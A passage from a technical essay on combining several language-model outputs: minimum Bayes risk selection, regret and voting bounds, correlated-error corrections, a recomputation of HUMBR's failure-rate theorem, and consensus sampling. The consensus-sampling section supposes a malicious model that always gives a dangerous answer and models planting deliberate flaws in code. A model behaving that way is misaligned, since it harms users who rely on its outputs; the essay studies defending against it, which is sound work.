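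A candidate that belongs to neither cluster can win too. Suppose half of the drafts say five years, 40% say two years, and the remaining 10% say "five years, or two in some cases". Let similarity be 0.9 between drafts of the same kind, 0.7 between a hedged draft and either of the other kinds, and 0.3 between a five-year draft and a two-year draft. A hedged draft then scores 0.72, while a correct five-year draft scores 0.64. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives an example in which a support assistant had to write either repair steps or an email asking for a replacement, and standard MBR selection chose a draft that mixed the two.

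Eikema and colleagues also built 3,000 sets of candidates that differed in form, such as questions and statements or lists and paragraphs. The chosen candidate was the most central one among candidates of the same form in 36% of cases with one common similarity measure and in 48% with another. These figures are not error rates, because the groups differed in form and not in truth. They do show that many real pools are poorly described as a few tight clusters with nothing between them.

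### A bound on the loss

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, give a bound that avoids clusters altogether. They imagine an ideal rule that scores each text by its average similarity to the answers people would write. The regret is the difference on this score between the ideal rule's choice and the choice that MBR selection makes from n model samples. All similarities lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

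regret ≤ 3√(log(1/δ)/n) + (36/n)√(d·log d) + 2·W.

The term 3√(log(1/δ)/n) covers chance variation in the samples. It shrinks as n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many samples. The term with d, the length of the embedding lists, covers the extra error from choosing among many texts with the same samples that score them. It shrinks faster, as 1/n, but is very large when n is small. The last term contains W, the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and people's answers. If each distribution is a heap of earth, W is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it moves.

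The proof by Ichihara and colleagues starts with the ideal choice's score under people's answers. It replaces people's answers with the model's, and then the model's full distribution with the n samples. On the samples, the rule's choice scores at least as high as the ideal one. The proof then undoes the two replacements for the rule's choice. Switching between people's and the model's answers changes a score by at most W, and the factor of 2 arises because the proof makes this switch twice. The sampling terms require the similarity to be an inner product of embeddings, which means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. Embedding similarity meets this requirement, but ROUGE-L, the other half of HUMBR's score, does not.

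The bound is very loose for realistic pools. With embedding lists of 768 entries, a common length, and δ = 5%, the two sampling terms together fall below 1, the largest possible regret, only at about 2,850 samples. Ichihara and colleagues illustrated the bound with simulations that used lists of 4 entries, and they note that they have not proved the bound to be tight.

The step on the samples also requires the ideal answer to be among the texts the rule can choose. Ichihara and colleagues treat the candidates and the possible outputs as the same set, but a pool of 16 drafts may not contain a good one. The bound covers mistakes in scoring but not the error that results from never having drawn a good candidate.

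We can avoid the dimension d with a simpler argument if we compare the chosen candidate only with the best one in the pool. Each candidate's score is an average of N − 1 independent similarities. By Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all N candidates together, every score is within √(log(2N/δ)/(2(N − 1))) of its long-run value with probability at least 1 − δ. The chosen candidate then falls short of the best one by at most twice that amount. At δ = 5%, this bound is 0.41 for 100 candidates and 0.15 for 1,000. We need no assumption about embeddings here, so the bound applies to HUMBR's mixed score.

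More sampling does not reduce the term 2·W. Suppose people would all give one answer, and the model gives it 70% of the time and otherwise gives an answer at a distance of 0.5 from it. Then W is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the bound never falls below 0.30. Nobody can compute W for a real model, because that would require going through all possible texts. Ichihara and colleagues offer a version with a computable term, 4√(log(1/δ)/D), where D is the number of training texts. For a million texts, this is less than 0.01. But that version assumes the model is a plain random sample of human answers, with no systematic difference from them. They say they do not intend it to apply directly to real systems.

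Even if W = 0, the chosen answer could still be false, because the bound compares the model with people, not the facts. If most people would write that goldfish forget everything within seconds, a model that imitates them perfectly has no regret when it repeats the myth.

Kamigaito and colleagues split the scoring error differently, using an identity that holds for any pool of drafts, independent or not. Suppose a human rater would score a draft at 0.8, and its similarities to three other drafts are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The average, 0.7, has a squared error of 0.01. This equals the average squared error of the three separate scores (0.037) minus their variance around their own average (0.027). If the separate scores stay equally accurate, more varied drafts therefore give a better average. In practice, the error and the variance tend to rise together, so making the drafts more varied may also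 make each score less accurate and bring no gain.

### A guarantee that does not need independence

Another guarantee uses only distances, not probability. Hsu and Sabato (2013), in *Loss Minimization and Parameter Estimation with Heavy Tails*, study how to choose one estimate from several when some may be wildly wrong. Their rule, which goes back to a 1983 textbook by Nemirovsky and Yudin, differs slightly from MBR selection. For each candidate, it finds the smallest ball centered there that contains more than half of all the candidates, including the candidate itself. It then chooses the candidate with the smallest ball.

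If more than half of the candidates lie within a distance r of the truth, the chosen candidate lies within 3r of it. The proof has three steps.

1. Any two candidates within r of the truth are within 2r of each other. A ball of radius 2r around any one of them therefore contains more than half of the pool.
2. The chosen candidate has the smallest ball, so its radius is at most 2r as well.
3. Two groups that each contain more than half of the pool must share a member. This member is within r of the truth and within 2r of the chosen candidate, so the chosen candidate is within 3r of the truth.

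The proof holds even if the candidates copied from one another or debated beforehand. Independence matters only for making it likely that most candidates are close to the truth. If each candidate independently has a probability of at least 2/3 of being within r of the truth, Hsu and Sabato show that more than half of N candidates are within r with probability at least 1 − e^(−N/18). This formula guarantees 95% only with 54 or more candidates, although a little over twenty are enough. The 2/3 figure also assumes unbiased errors, because by Condorcet's theorem, if the probability is below one half, adding candidates makes a majority close to the truth less likely.

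The factor of 3 cannot be improved in general. For example, suppose the truth is at 1 on a number line, with four candidates at 0, two at 2 and four at 4. Six of the ten are within 1 of the truth. The smallest ball around each candidate that contains more than half of the pool has radius 2, so all ten tie, and the rule may return a candidate at 4, three units from the truth. Hsu and Sabato prove that no rule that must choose one of the candidates can guarantee a smaller factor for all kinds of distance.

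MBR selection has a weaker guarantee when the good majority is small. Hsu and Sabato prove that if a share 1/2 + α of the candidates lies within r of the truth (this α is unrelated to HUMBR's weight), the candidate with the smallest average distance to the others lies within (2 + 1/(2α))r of it. The bound is 7r when 60% of the candidates are within r of the truth and 4r when 75% are, and it grows without limit as the share approaches one half.

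MBR selection and the smallest-ball rule can choose different drafts from the same pool. In a pool of ten drafts, six are nearly right, each at a distance of 1 from the truth and 2 from one another. The other four are identical and wrong, at a distance of 4 from each good draft and 5 from the truth. A good draft's average distance to the others is 2.9 and a wrong draft's is 2.7, so MBR selection returns a wrong draft. The smallest-ball rule returns a good one, because a ball of radius 2 around a good draft contains a majority of the pool, while a ball around a wrong draft needs a radius of 4. As with the stock phrase above, exact repetition gives a minority extra weight in an average.

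The smallest-ball rule is not always better. If 30% of the drafts are correct and the rest are scattered, MBR selection usually works well, but a ball around a correct draft must include distant errors to contain a majority, so the guarantee does not apply. A cautious user could run both rules and have a person check the drafts when the rules disagree.

These proofs require a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two texts is never greater than the total distance going through a third. Counting the facts on which two texts differ gives such a distance, but subtracting HUMBR's score from 1 does not. The distance also has to measure the differences that matter. Draft D is very close to the truth in wording, so a guarantee about wording would not protect a firm that relied on it and destroyed its records after two years.

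Large distances can also justify declining to answer. In *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) consider the answer, out of all possible ones, with the smallest average distance to the model's answers. The truth cannot have a smaller average distance, so the model's answers are on average at least that far from the truth. When the rule can choose only among the candidates, the triangle inequality still guarantees that their average distance from the truth is at least half the most central candidate's average distance from the others. For example, if the most central draft differs from the others on 40% of the facts on average, the drafts are wrong on at least 20% of the facts on average.

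The reverse does not hold, since a pool of identical false answers has an average distance of zero. Low agreement does not prove that the chosen answer is wrong either, because it may be the one correct draft among scattered errors. A consensus threshold is therefore a sound way to detect unreliable pools, though it will reject some good answers.

### Few errors in each answer

Long documents often contain a few errors, so no draft is simply right or wrong. Suppose an answer has M fields, such as dates, amounts and names. Each candidate gets each field wrong independently with probability ε, and no two candidates give the same wrong value.

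Compare a candidate that has e errors with another candidate. They disagree on all e of those fields, because the other candidate has either the right value or a different wrong one. On the remaining M − e fields, they disagree whenever the other candidate is wrong, which happens at a rate of ε. The expected number of disagreements is

e + (M − e)ε = Mε + e(1 − ε).

With M = 20 and ε = 0.05, a candidate with no errors disagrees with another on 1 field on average. A candidate with one error disagrees on 1.95, and one with two errors on 2.9. The most central candidate therefore tends to be the one with the fewest errors.

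In a pool of N = 8, the tendency is almost a certainty. Each error in a candidate adds seven disagreements to its own total and one to each other candidate's, leaving it six worse off relative to a flawless candidate. A flawed candidate could match a flawless one only if seven of the eight candidates had errors in the same field, which is extremely unlikely at an error rate of 5%.

A single draft is free of errors with probability 0.95^20, or 36%. At least one of eight drafts is free of errors 97% of the time, and MBR selection will almost always select it. The 3r guarantee is very loose in this setting because most drafts have at most one error, so it ensures only that the smallest-ball rule returns a draft with at most three errors.

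Choosing a whole draft works less well as documents get longer, because flawless drafts become rare. Voting on each field separately avoids this problem. With eight candidates and wrong values that never coincide, the right value wins its field whenever at least two candidates have it. The vote fails on about 6 fields in a billion.

| Fields | One draft without errors | Most central of 8 without errors | Field-by-field vote without errors |
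|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 97% | over 99.999% |
| 40 | 13% | 67% | over 99.999% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 5% | over 99.999% |

At 100 fields, the most central of eight drafts has about two errors on average, compared with five for a typical draft. That is a worthwhile improvement, but not enough for a lawyer who can't accept even one invented clause. Voting on each clause would also produce a fully correct summary in the earlier example, where each of ten forty-clause summaries has one invented clause in a different place.

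At an error rate of 5%, a vote among eight would get all 20 fields right more than 99% of the time, even if all wrong values for a field were the same and ties counted as failures. Most of this accuracy comes from the independence of the errors, and dispersal of the wrong values improves it only slightly.

Tomov and colleagues prove that voting part by part is the best possible rule when the loss is the number of wrong parts. Because the loss adds up over the parts, the rule can minimise it for each part separately, and the value that most candidates give has the smallest expected loss. When the answer is a list, the rule keeps every item that at least half of the candidates include.

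This method has its own drawbacks. Parts that are right separately may not fit together. Suppose one draft has a contract starting in 2020, running for three years and ending in 2023. Another gives 2020, five years and 2025, and a third gives 2022, three years and 2025. Each draft is consistent, but the vote produces a three-year contract from 2020 to 2025. Someone also has to split the texts into comparable fields and turn the winning values back into prose. If a language model does this, it can introduce new errors, which is why Fang and colleagues prefer returning an existing draft to asking a model to summarise the pool. A vote can also produce an empty answer. Tomov and colleagues ask which oceans border the United States and imagine the answers Pacific, Atlantic and Indian, once each, so no item reaches half.

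Tomov and colleagues compared the approaches on questions with several correct answers, using 20 samples per question. They counted the items that each final answer wrongly included or left out. For the small open model Gemma 3 4B, the average was 0.88 for a single sample, 0.84 for the most central whole sample and 0.73 for the item-by-item vote. For the larger Qwen3-30B, the figures were 0.60, 0.55 and 0.53. The methods rank as the theory predicts, but the gains are far smaller than in the table above. An item-by-item vote gets an item wrong only if at least half of the samples do, so all the errors that remained after the vote were ones the model had repeated across samples.

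## Bounds when errors are correlated: how much of the guarantee survives

The exponential bounds for voting come from multiplying probabilities, which requires independent draws. Fresh draws from one model on a fixed question are independent. But a developer usually wants one failure rate for a whole system, across many questions and perhaps several models, and the candidates tend to be wrong on the same questions. A common fix is to keep the formula for independent candidates but use a smaller, "effective" number of them. This gives the exact variance of the vote, but its estimate of the probability that the vote is wrong can be far off.

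### The variance of a correlated vote

Score each of N candidates 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let μ be the error rate and ρ the error correlation between any two candidates. A single score has variance μ(1 − μ), so the formula for numerical answers gives

variance of the wrong share = μ(1 − μ) · (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N.

The effective sample size for votes is therefore also N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), and *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) traces the correction to the statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965. Survey researchers need it because people in the same household or village tend to answer alike. It has since become popular for panels of language models, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) states one such result in its title.

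With ρ = 0.1, ten candidates are worth 5.3 independent ones, a hundred are worth 9.2 and a thousand are worth 9.9. The limit is 1/ρ, or 10.

The limit exists because only the candidates' separate errors cancel. Suppose each candidate is wrong 60% of the time on a hard question and 5% of the time on an easy one. Every candidate faces the same question, so with enough candidates the wrong share settles near 60% or 5% rather than at the average across questions. The variance that remains, ρμ(1 − μ), is the variance of the error rate between questions. Aksu (2026) proves this in *Odds Law* for any voters who are independent once their shared circumstances are fixed.

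The formula also assumes that all candidates have the same error variance. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) warns that when the variances differ, as in a pool of strong and weak models, the formula no longer gives the variance ratio for the plain average of errors.

### The same correlation with different failure rates

A vote can be reliable even if the correct answer's share never converges, as long as that share stays above one half. To illustrate this, we can compare two pools of candidates on questions with two possible answers.

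| | Pool 1 | Pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a candidate is right | 90% on half the questions, 60% on the rest | 80% on nine tenths of the questions, 30% on the rest |
| Average accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Error correlation | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Majority of 101 candidates is wrong | 1% | 10% |
| Majority of unlimited candidates is wrong | 0% | 10% |

The two pools have the same accuracy and the same correlation, so they also have the same effective sample size, 7.8 for 101 candidates. In the first pool, correlation only makes the vote's error fall more slowly as candidates are added, while in the second it keeps the error above a fixed level however many are added.

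Aksu's theorem gives the general error floor as the probability that shared circumstances make each voter more likely to be wrong than right. When the shared circumstance is the question itself, the floor is the share of questions with a negative margin, the same limit that applied to drawing unlimited samples from a single model.

A formula that uses only the accuracy and the effective sample size gives the same error rate for both pools. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses such a formula, which treats the vote count as normally distributed with the right variance, and calls it an approximation. For 101 candidates, it gives an error rate of about 5% for both pools, which is five times the true rate for the first and half the true rate for the second.

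### HUMBR's theorem for several models

Fang and colleagues criticise earlier work for assuming independence, and their Theorem 3.2 is meant to avoid that assumption. The system has K models that each produce M samples, for a total of N = KM. On each question, each model's error rate is drawn from a Beta distribution, and each of its M samples is wrong with that probability. The distribution has mean μ, and its spread sets the correlation ρ between samples from the same model. Its parameters are μ(1/ρ − 1) and (1 − μ)(1/ρ − 1).

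At μ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this distribution puts most of its weight near 0 and a little near 1. Four samples are then all right 81% of the time and all wrong 3% of the time. If the samples were independent, all four would be wrong on one question in 10,000.

In the theorem, a failure occurs whenever the fraction of wrong answers among all N samples reaches the consensus threshold τ. The failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of every combination of wrong-answer counts that reaches τ. Each combination's probability is the product of the K models' separate probabilities.

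This calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because it treats all wrong samples as agreeing with one another. Twelve wrong samples out of sixteen count as a failure even if they give twelve different answers, none of which could win a vote. If each wrong sample chose independently between just two false answers with equal probability, all twelve would agree only once in 2,048 cases.

The product is optimistic, however, because it assumes that the models err independently, so that a question one model gets wrong is no harder than usual for the others. Meta's deployment used two Gemini models from Google and two of its own Llama models, and an obscure or ambiguous statute would probably be hard for more than one of the four.

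*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) uses the same Beta distribution in the opposite way, with three models sharing a single accuracy on each question. As the correlation rises from 0 to 1, the accuracy of their majority falls steadily from the value in Condorcet's theorem to the accuracy of a single model. Neither use of the distribution is quite realistic, since different models share some difficulties but not all. The choice between them greatly affects HUMBR's failure rate, as its own worked example can show.

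### The worked example, recomputed

Fang and colleagues take K = 4 models with M = 4 samples each, an error rate of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.7. Since 0.7 × 16 is 11.2, at least twelve of the sixteen samples must be wrong for a failure. They also offer a closed-form bound, which puts an effective sample size into Hoeffding's inequality:

P(failure) ≤ exp(−2·N_eff·(τ − μ)²), with N_eff = KM/(1 + (M − 1)ρ).

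Their example gives only rounded values. The exact sum and the closed form differ from these, and from each other, by large factors.

| | Independent samples | ρ = 0.5 within each model |
|---|---|---|
| Value that Fang and colleagues give | about 10^−8 | about 10^−4 |
| Exact sum from Theorem 3.2 | 1.2 × 10^−9 | 2.0 × 10^−4 |
| Closed-form bound | 9.9 × 10^−6 | 0.010 |

For independent samples, nearly all of the exact sum comes from the 1,820 ways for exactly twelve samples to be wrong, each with probability 0.1^12 × 0.9^4. With correlation, the largest contribution comes from questions on which three models are wrong on every sample and the fourth is right on every sample, which happens with probability 4 × 0.0298^3 × 0.806, or about 9 × 10^−5.

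Fang and colleagues say that correlation raises the risk by four orders of magnitude. The exact sum gives a factor of about 160,000, or slightly more than five orders of magnitude, so their qualitative point is right but they understate the increase. Both figures account only for correlation within each model. If all sixteen samples share one error rate per question, drawn from the same Beta distribution, the exact failure probability is 0.043, more than 200 times the theorem's value.

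### A sample-size rule without a solution

From the closed form, Fang and colleagues derive the number of samples per model needed to keep the failure probability below a tolerance ε:

M ≥ ln(1/ε)(1 − ρ) / (2K(τ − μ)² − ρ·ln(1/ε)).

With the paper's example values and a tolerance of 10^−4, the denominator is 2.88 − 4.61, which is negative, so no number of samples from four models satisfies the bound. Meeting that tolerance requires an effective sample size of 12.8, but four models with ρ = 0.5 cannot exceed K/ρ = 8. Even with unlimited samples, the closed form stays above 0.003.

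More models would help. The rule requires eleven samples from each of seven models, or 77 in all, but only four from each of eight, or 32 in all. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' advice to add models rather than samples, but it depends entirely on the added models failing independently.

They also report that their optimisation for a tolerance of 10^−4 gave four models with four samples each, the design that Meta deployed. The closed form cannot have justified this design at ρ = 0.5, but the exact sum nearly does at τ = 0.7. At the deployment's threshold of 0.8, a failure requires thirteen wrong samples, and the exact sum falls to 4.7 × 10^−5, within the tolerance.

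That last calculation would support the deployment only if the deployment's threshold were a share of samples. In the theorem, τ is such a share, but the algorithm compares τ with an average similarity. Suppose nine of sixteen drafts wrongly say that firms must keep their records for two years, and the other seven correctly say five years in otherwise identical words. As in the earlier example, the two versions have a similarity of 0.86. A two-year draft then scores (8 × 1 + 7 × 0.86)/15 = 0.93, and a five-year draft scores 0.92. Both scores exceed the threshold of 0.8, so the algorithm returns a two-year draft, which is false. Under the theorem, this is not a failure, because only 56% of the drafts are wrong, which is less than 80%.

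In the theorem's model with ρ = 0.5, at least nine of the sixteen samples are wrong with probability 0.0035, which is eighteen times the failure probability at τ = 0.7. The theorem therefore doesn't bound how often the algorithm returns a hallucination, even when all its assumptions about the models hold.

### A shared error that the closed form misses

A simple case shows that the closed form isn't a safe substitute for the exact sum, even though it was larger in both columns of the table. Suppose a model gives 100 candidates per question. On 1% of questions it has learned a false fact, and all 100 candidates repeat it. On all other questions, each candidate is wrong independently with probability 10%.

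Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe shared errors similarly in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*. They use a hidden variable that, when switched on, pushes many candidates toward the same wrong answer. Statisticians call such an event a common shock.

The average error rate is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.109. The error rate has a variance of 0.0080 between questions. Dividing this by 0.109 × 0.891 gives an error correlation of 0.083, so the effective sample size is 100/(1 + 99 × 0.083), or 10.9. With a threshold of 0.7, the closed form gives

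exp(−2 × 10.9 × (0.7 − 0.109)²) = 0.0005.

Every shock produces a unanimous false answer, so the true failure rate is 0.01, twenty times the supposed upper limit.

Stricter settings make the discrepancy worse, because the closed form falls while the true rate stays at 1%. The closed form falls to about one in a million if the threshold rises to 0.9, and to 0.0002 if the number of candidates grows without limit at the original threshold.

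Hoeffding's inequality gives an exponential bound because many independent contributions would all have to go wrong together, but a common shock makes them all go wrong at once. The effective sample size matches the variance of the vote, but two votes with the same variance can have very different chances of an extreme result. Using the effective sample size in Hoeffding's inequality is therefore a heuristic, and the resulting bound may be too high or too low.

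One of two valid repairs is to treat each model's share of wrong answers as a single quantity between 0 and 1 and apply Hoeffding's inequality to those K quantities. Answers from the same model can then depend on each other in any way, but the models must still be independent of one another. For Fang and colleagues' example, the bound is exp(−2 × 4 × 0.6²) = 0.056, and a tolerance of 10^−4 would require thirteen models.

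The other repair is the one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance v of the wrong share and allows any dependence at all:

P(wrong share ≥ τ) ≤ v/(v + (τ − μ)²).

The effective sample size can legitimately enter this bound through v. The bound is 0.025 in the common-shock case, safely above the true 0.01, and 0.038 in the HUMBR example. These guarantees are modest compared with 10^−4, and adding candidates barely improves them once the correlation dominates the variance. Even with unlimited candidates, the common-shock bound falls only to 0.022.

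Any rule that uses only agreement fails at least as often as the models share an error, so no valid bound on its failure rate can be lower than the rate of shared errors. A firm that wants a failure rate of 10^−4 would have to show that its models share a false answer on fewer than one question in 10,000. To show this with 95% confidence by direct testing, it would need to check about 30,000 questions against an answer key and find no shared false answers, and few legal departments have a test set that large.

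### A model with one shared factor

In practice, shared difficulty probably comes in degrees, unlike a shock that is either on or off. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, model it with a single continuous factor. Their committees approve or reject proposals, such as a factual claim or a piece of code. Each member i has a hidden score

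√ρ·W + √(1 − ρ)·ε_i,

where W is common to all members and ε_i is specific to one. Both follow the standard bell curve. A member judges a proposal correctly if this score is below a cutoff, which sits where the member is right with probability p.

In a very large committee, the individual parts ε_i spread evenly around zero. Half of the members then have scores above √ρ·W and half have scores below it, so the majority is wrong exactly when √ρ·W exceeds the cutoff. If Φ(x) denotes the share of a bell curve that lies below x, the cutoff is Φ⁻¹(p), and the error of an unlimited majority is

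Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ).

Banks use the same mathematics to model loans that default together in a recession. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) had already proved the same lower bound for groups of language models.

| Correlation ρ of the hidden scores | Floor if each member is right 80% of the time | Floor if each member is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 0.003% |
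| 0.4 | 9% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 14% | 5% |
| 1 | 20% | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.6, a committee of unlimited size whose members are each right 80% of the time eliminates less than a third of the errors a single member would make. More accurate members help more than their raw accuracies suggest, because the shared factor has to be more extreme to cause them to err.

The ρ in the table is a correlation between hidden scores, which is higher than the ordinary correlation between votes. When members are right half the time, for example, a hidden correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of one third. Using the hidden value in the formula for effective sample size would understate how many independent votes the committee is worth.

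The model also produces a floor at every positive correlation, because W follows a bell curve and so always has some chance of being extreme enough to make everyone wrong. This floor comes from the choice of curve, not from correlation itself. At the 75% accuracy and 0.12 ordinary correlation of the two pools above, the one-factor model gives a floor of about 7%, while the pools themselves had floors of 0% and 10%.

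### How well the one-factor model fits

Li and Hai tested their model on 174,384 votes by 28 language models, which judged whether evidence supported a claim, whether a mathematical solution was correct, whether a program worked, and whether an answer was true or a common misconception. Li and Hai estimated accuracies and correlations on half of the items, then predicted the penalty for mistakes by committees of three to nine voters on the other half. They did this for every possible voting threshold and for five ratios between the penalty for a wrong approval and that for a wrong rejection.

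| Assumption about errors | R² (1 is a perfect prediction) | Typical prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.840 | 0.193 |
| One shared factor, with a single correlation | 0.906 | 0.148 |
| A separate correlation for each pair of voters | 0.967 | 0.088 |

Typical error is measured on a scale where rejecting everything has a cost of 1. R² overstates how well the independence model performs, because much of the variation in cost comes from the voting thresholds and cost ratios, which all three versions take into account. Compared with independence, the single shared factor reduces typical error by about a quarter, and separate correlations reduce it by more than half. Describing how a committee's members err together therefore takes more than one number.

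One factor mostly accounts for the pairwise correlations if each model can depend on it to a different degree. The correlations averaged 0.55 in size, and the fitted values differed from them by 0.11 on average. The weaker predictions in the table come from a stricter version that gives every pair the same correlation.

The test used committees of at most nine voters, too few to reach the floor. Li and Hai also tracked committees as they grew from three models to 25. The average loss from mistakes fell from 0.245 to 0.194 for checking claims, from 0.527 to 0.458 for code and from 0.522 to 0.467 for misconceptions. For mathematics it rose slightly, from 0.895 to 0.921. If every model had been better than chance and independent of the others, adding 22 votes should have reduced the loss far more. A floor would produce such small gains, but so could adding weaker models as the committee grew.

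Modelling the correlations also slightly improved the choice of voting threshold. The average loss (multiplied by 100) was 60.25 for simple majority, 52.50 for the best threshold under assumed independence and 50.77 for the best threshold with correlations included. Most of the improvement over simple majority came from weighing the two kinds of mistakes properly. A model that assumes independence can therefore be adequate for choosing a rule but unsafe for predicting how rarely that rule will fail.

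### When unanimity is weaker evidence than a near-unanimous vote

Li and Hai allow errors to be more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. Unanimous approval may then be weaker evidence that a proposal is good than approval with one dissent.

When voters are subject to a common shock, a unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a vote with one dissent. Suppose nine voters each approve a good proposal independently with probability 0.75. On a bad proposal, a shared misconception makes all nine approve in 5% of cases, and otherwise each approves independently with probability 0.25. Nine approvals then occur 7.5% of the time for good proposals and 5% of the time for bad ones, so unanimity favours a good proposal by only 1.5 to 1. A single dissent rules out the shared misconception, so eight approvals occur 22.5% of the time for good proposals but only about 0.01% of the time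 for bad ones, a ratio of roughly 2,300 to 1.

The example is extreme, since a real misconception would probably leave the occasional dissenter. But it casts doubt on the usual remedy of raising the consensus threshold when mistakes are serious. A threshold of 100% would accept the unanimous votes in this example and reject the more trustworthy ones.

### When a larger pool is a more correlated one

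All the formulas so far keep ρ fixed as the pool grows. In practice, someone adding models may start with the most dissimilar ones and soon have to add similar ones. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar (2025), in *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models*, study rising correlation within a single network, which processes the same input in P parallel streams and averages the results. The variance v of the average follows the formula for numerical answers, with P in place of N. Their bound on the probability of an error of at least δ is v/(v + δ²). They then let ρ grow with P and prove that the bound first falls and then rises.

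Additional candidates can be harmful if the correlation grows with the number of streams, whereas a fixed correlation only makes them useless. Suppose ρ is 0 for a single stream and increases by 0.02 with each further one. If each stream has a variance of 1, the variance of the average falls from 1 for one stream to 0.295 for four and 0.246 for seven. It then climbs to 0.344 for sixteen, so sixteen streams do worse than four.

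The bound v/(v + δ²) needs a correction because it is valid only for errors in one direction, and Chakrabarti and Balachundhar count both. If a stream is always off by exactly δ, upwards half the time and downwards half the time, then v = δ² and the stream fails every time, but the bound gives 50%. The ordinary two-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality, v/δ², is valid for errors in either direction. It is U-shaped under the same conditions, because it also rises and falls with v.

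The experiments used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with one, two, four or eight streams. As streams were added, reliability on hallucination tests rose to a peak and then declined, and the bound explained 94.3% of the variation after two constants were fitted. With only four stream counts and one model, the fit supports the general shape of the curve more than any particular optimum. The best number of streams also varied by task, with four doing best on three hallucination-detection tests and one doing best on three of the four factual-knowledge tests. The formula for numerical answers would suggest this, since averaging reduces noise but cannot supply a fact that the network never learned.

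### Consensus sampling: a guarantee without independence

Every bound above weakens as correlation grows. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a guarantee that assumes nothing about correlation. It requires that enough of the models be safe, meaning that each seldom produces an unacceptable output. The rest may be unreliable or even malicious, and the user need not know which they are.

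The method uses the probabilities that the models assign to an answer, as well as the answers. The user believes that at least s of the k models are safe.

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Look up the probability that each of the k models gives to this answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values divided by the average of all k.
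4. If the answer is not accepted, start again. After R failed rounds, decline to answer.

If only one model considers an answer likely, the s smallest probabilities the models give it are low, so the method rarely accepts it. If s = k, however, the method accepts every answer and returns one from a random model.

The proof of safety is short. In one round, the chance of drawing a particular answer is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels that average and leaves the average of the s smallest. This is never more than the average over any chosen set of s models, including the safest ones. Adding up over all unacceptable answers and over R rounds gives

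risk ≤ R × (average risk of the safest s models).

This argument does not assume that the models err independently, so the inequality holds for every prompt even if they share training data or copy one another.

Suppose three models and s = 2. Model A gives the right answer with probability 0.80, a dangerous false answer X with probability 0.01 and another false answer with probability 0.19. Model B gives the right answer with probability 0.70, X with probability 0.01 and a different false answer with probability 0.29. Model C is malicious and always gives X. Each round then returns the right answer with probability (0 + 0.70)/2 = 0.35 and X with probability (0.01 + 0.01)/2 = 0.01. It never returns the other false answers, because only one model gives each of them. Over up to ten rounds, the method returns the right answer 96.1% of the time, returns X 2.7% of the time and declines 1.2% of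 the time. The guarantee limits the probability of X to 10 × 0.01, or 10%.

For ordinary hallucinations the guarantee is much less useful. If all false answers count as unacceptable, models A and B have risks of 0.20 and 0.30, and the bound is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The method did well here because A and B made different mistakes. The theorem does not assume this, and its bound does not tighten when it happens. Kalai and colleagues are concerned with rarer and more serious dangers, such as deliberately planted flaws in code, which a safe model would almost never produce by accident. They require each safe model's risk to be far below 1/R.

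Shared errors also limit consensus sampling. If A and B had both learned the same false answer and gave it 30% of the time, consensus sampling would often return it. Unlike an effective sample size, the bound includes this risk explicitly, through the safe models' own error rates. It does not guarantee that agreement will make the system more accurate than its best members.

However, the method may decline to answer. How often it does so depends on the overlap between the safe models, which is the total probability they have in common. Kalai and colleagues prove an upper limit on this rate when more than half of the models are safe. With three models, two of them safe, the limit after R rounds is (1 − overlap/2)^R. Models A and B have an overlap of 0.71, so the limit after ten rounds is 1.2%, close to the exact figure.

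Two models' outputs can overlap heavily for short answers, but usually not for long texts. Two reliable models may explain the same statute correctly and still give almost no probability to each other's exact wording. Kalai and colleagues note that the overlap can shrink exponentially with output length, so the method would abstain almost every time. They suggest ways to increase the overlap, but leave most of that work to future research. For a legal summary, MBR selection can at least detect agreement between differently worded drafts, although it offers no comparable protection if one of the models is malicious.

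## Shared bias: what agreement cannot reveal without outside information

Consensus sampling protects a user only if enough of the models are safe, and the user needs some reason other than the models' agreement to believe that they are. The other guarantees have similar premises, such as a positive margin or a low rate of shared errors. The votes alone can't show whether these premises hold.

### Two worlds with the same votes

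Suppose many models answer a yes-or-no question, and 70% of them say yes. This could happen because the answer is yes and each model had a 70% chance of being right, or because the answer is no and a common misconception gave each model a 70% chance of being wrong. Any given pattern of votes has the same probability in both cases.

A rule that uses only the votes therefore outputs yes equally often in both worlds. If it is right with probability r in the first world, it is right with probability at most 1 − r in the second, so no such rule can be right more than half the time in both. Collecting more votes only makes the estimate of the 70% more precise. Votes on more questions don't help either, because each question could belong to either world.

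Most people would bet on the first world, and they would usually be right, because most questions do not mislead most models. But they know that from earlier questions whose answers someone checked.

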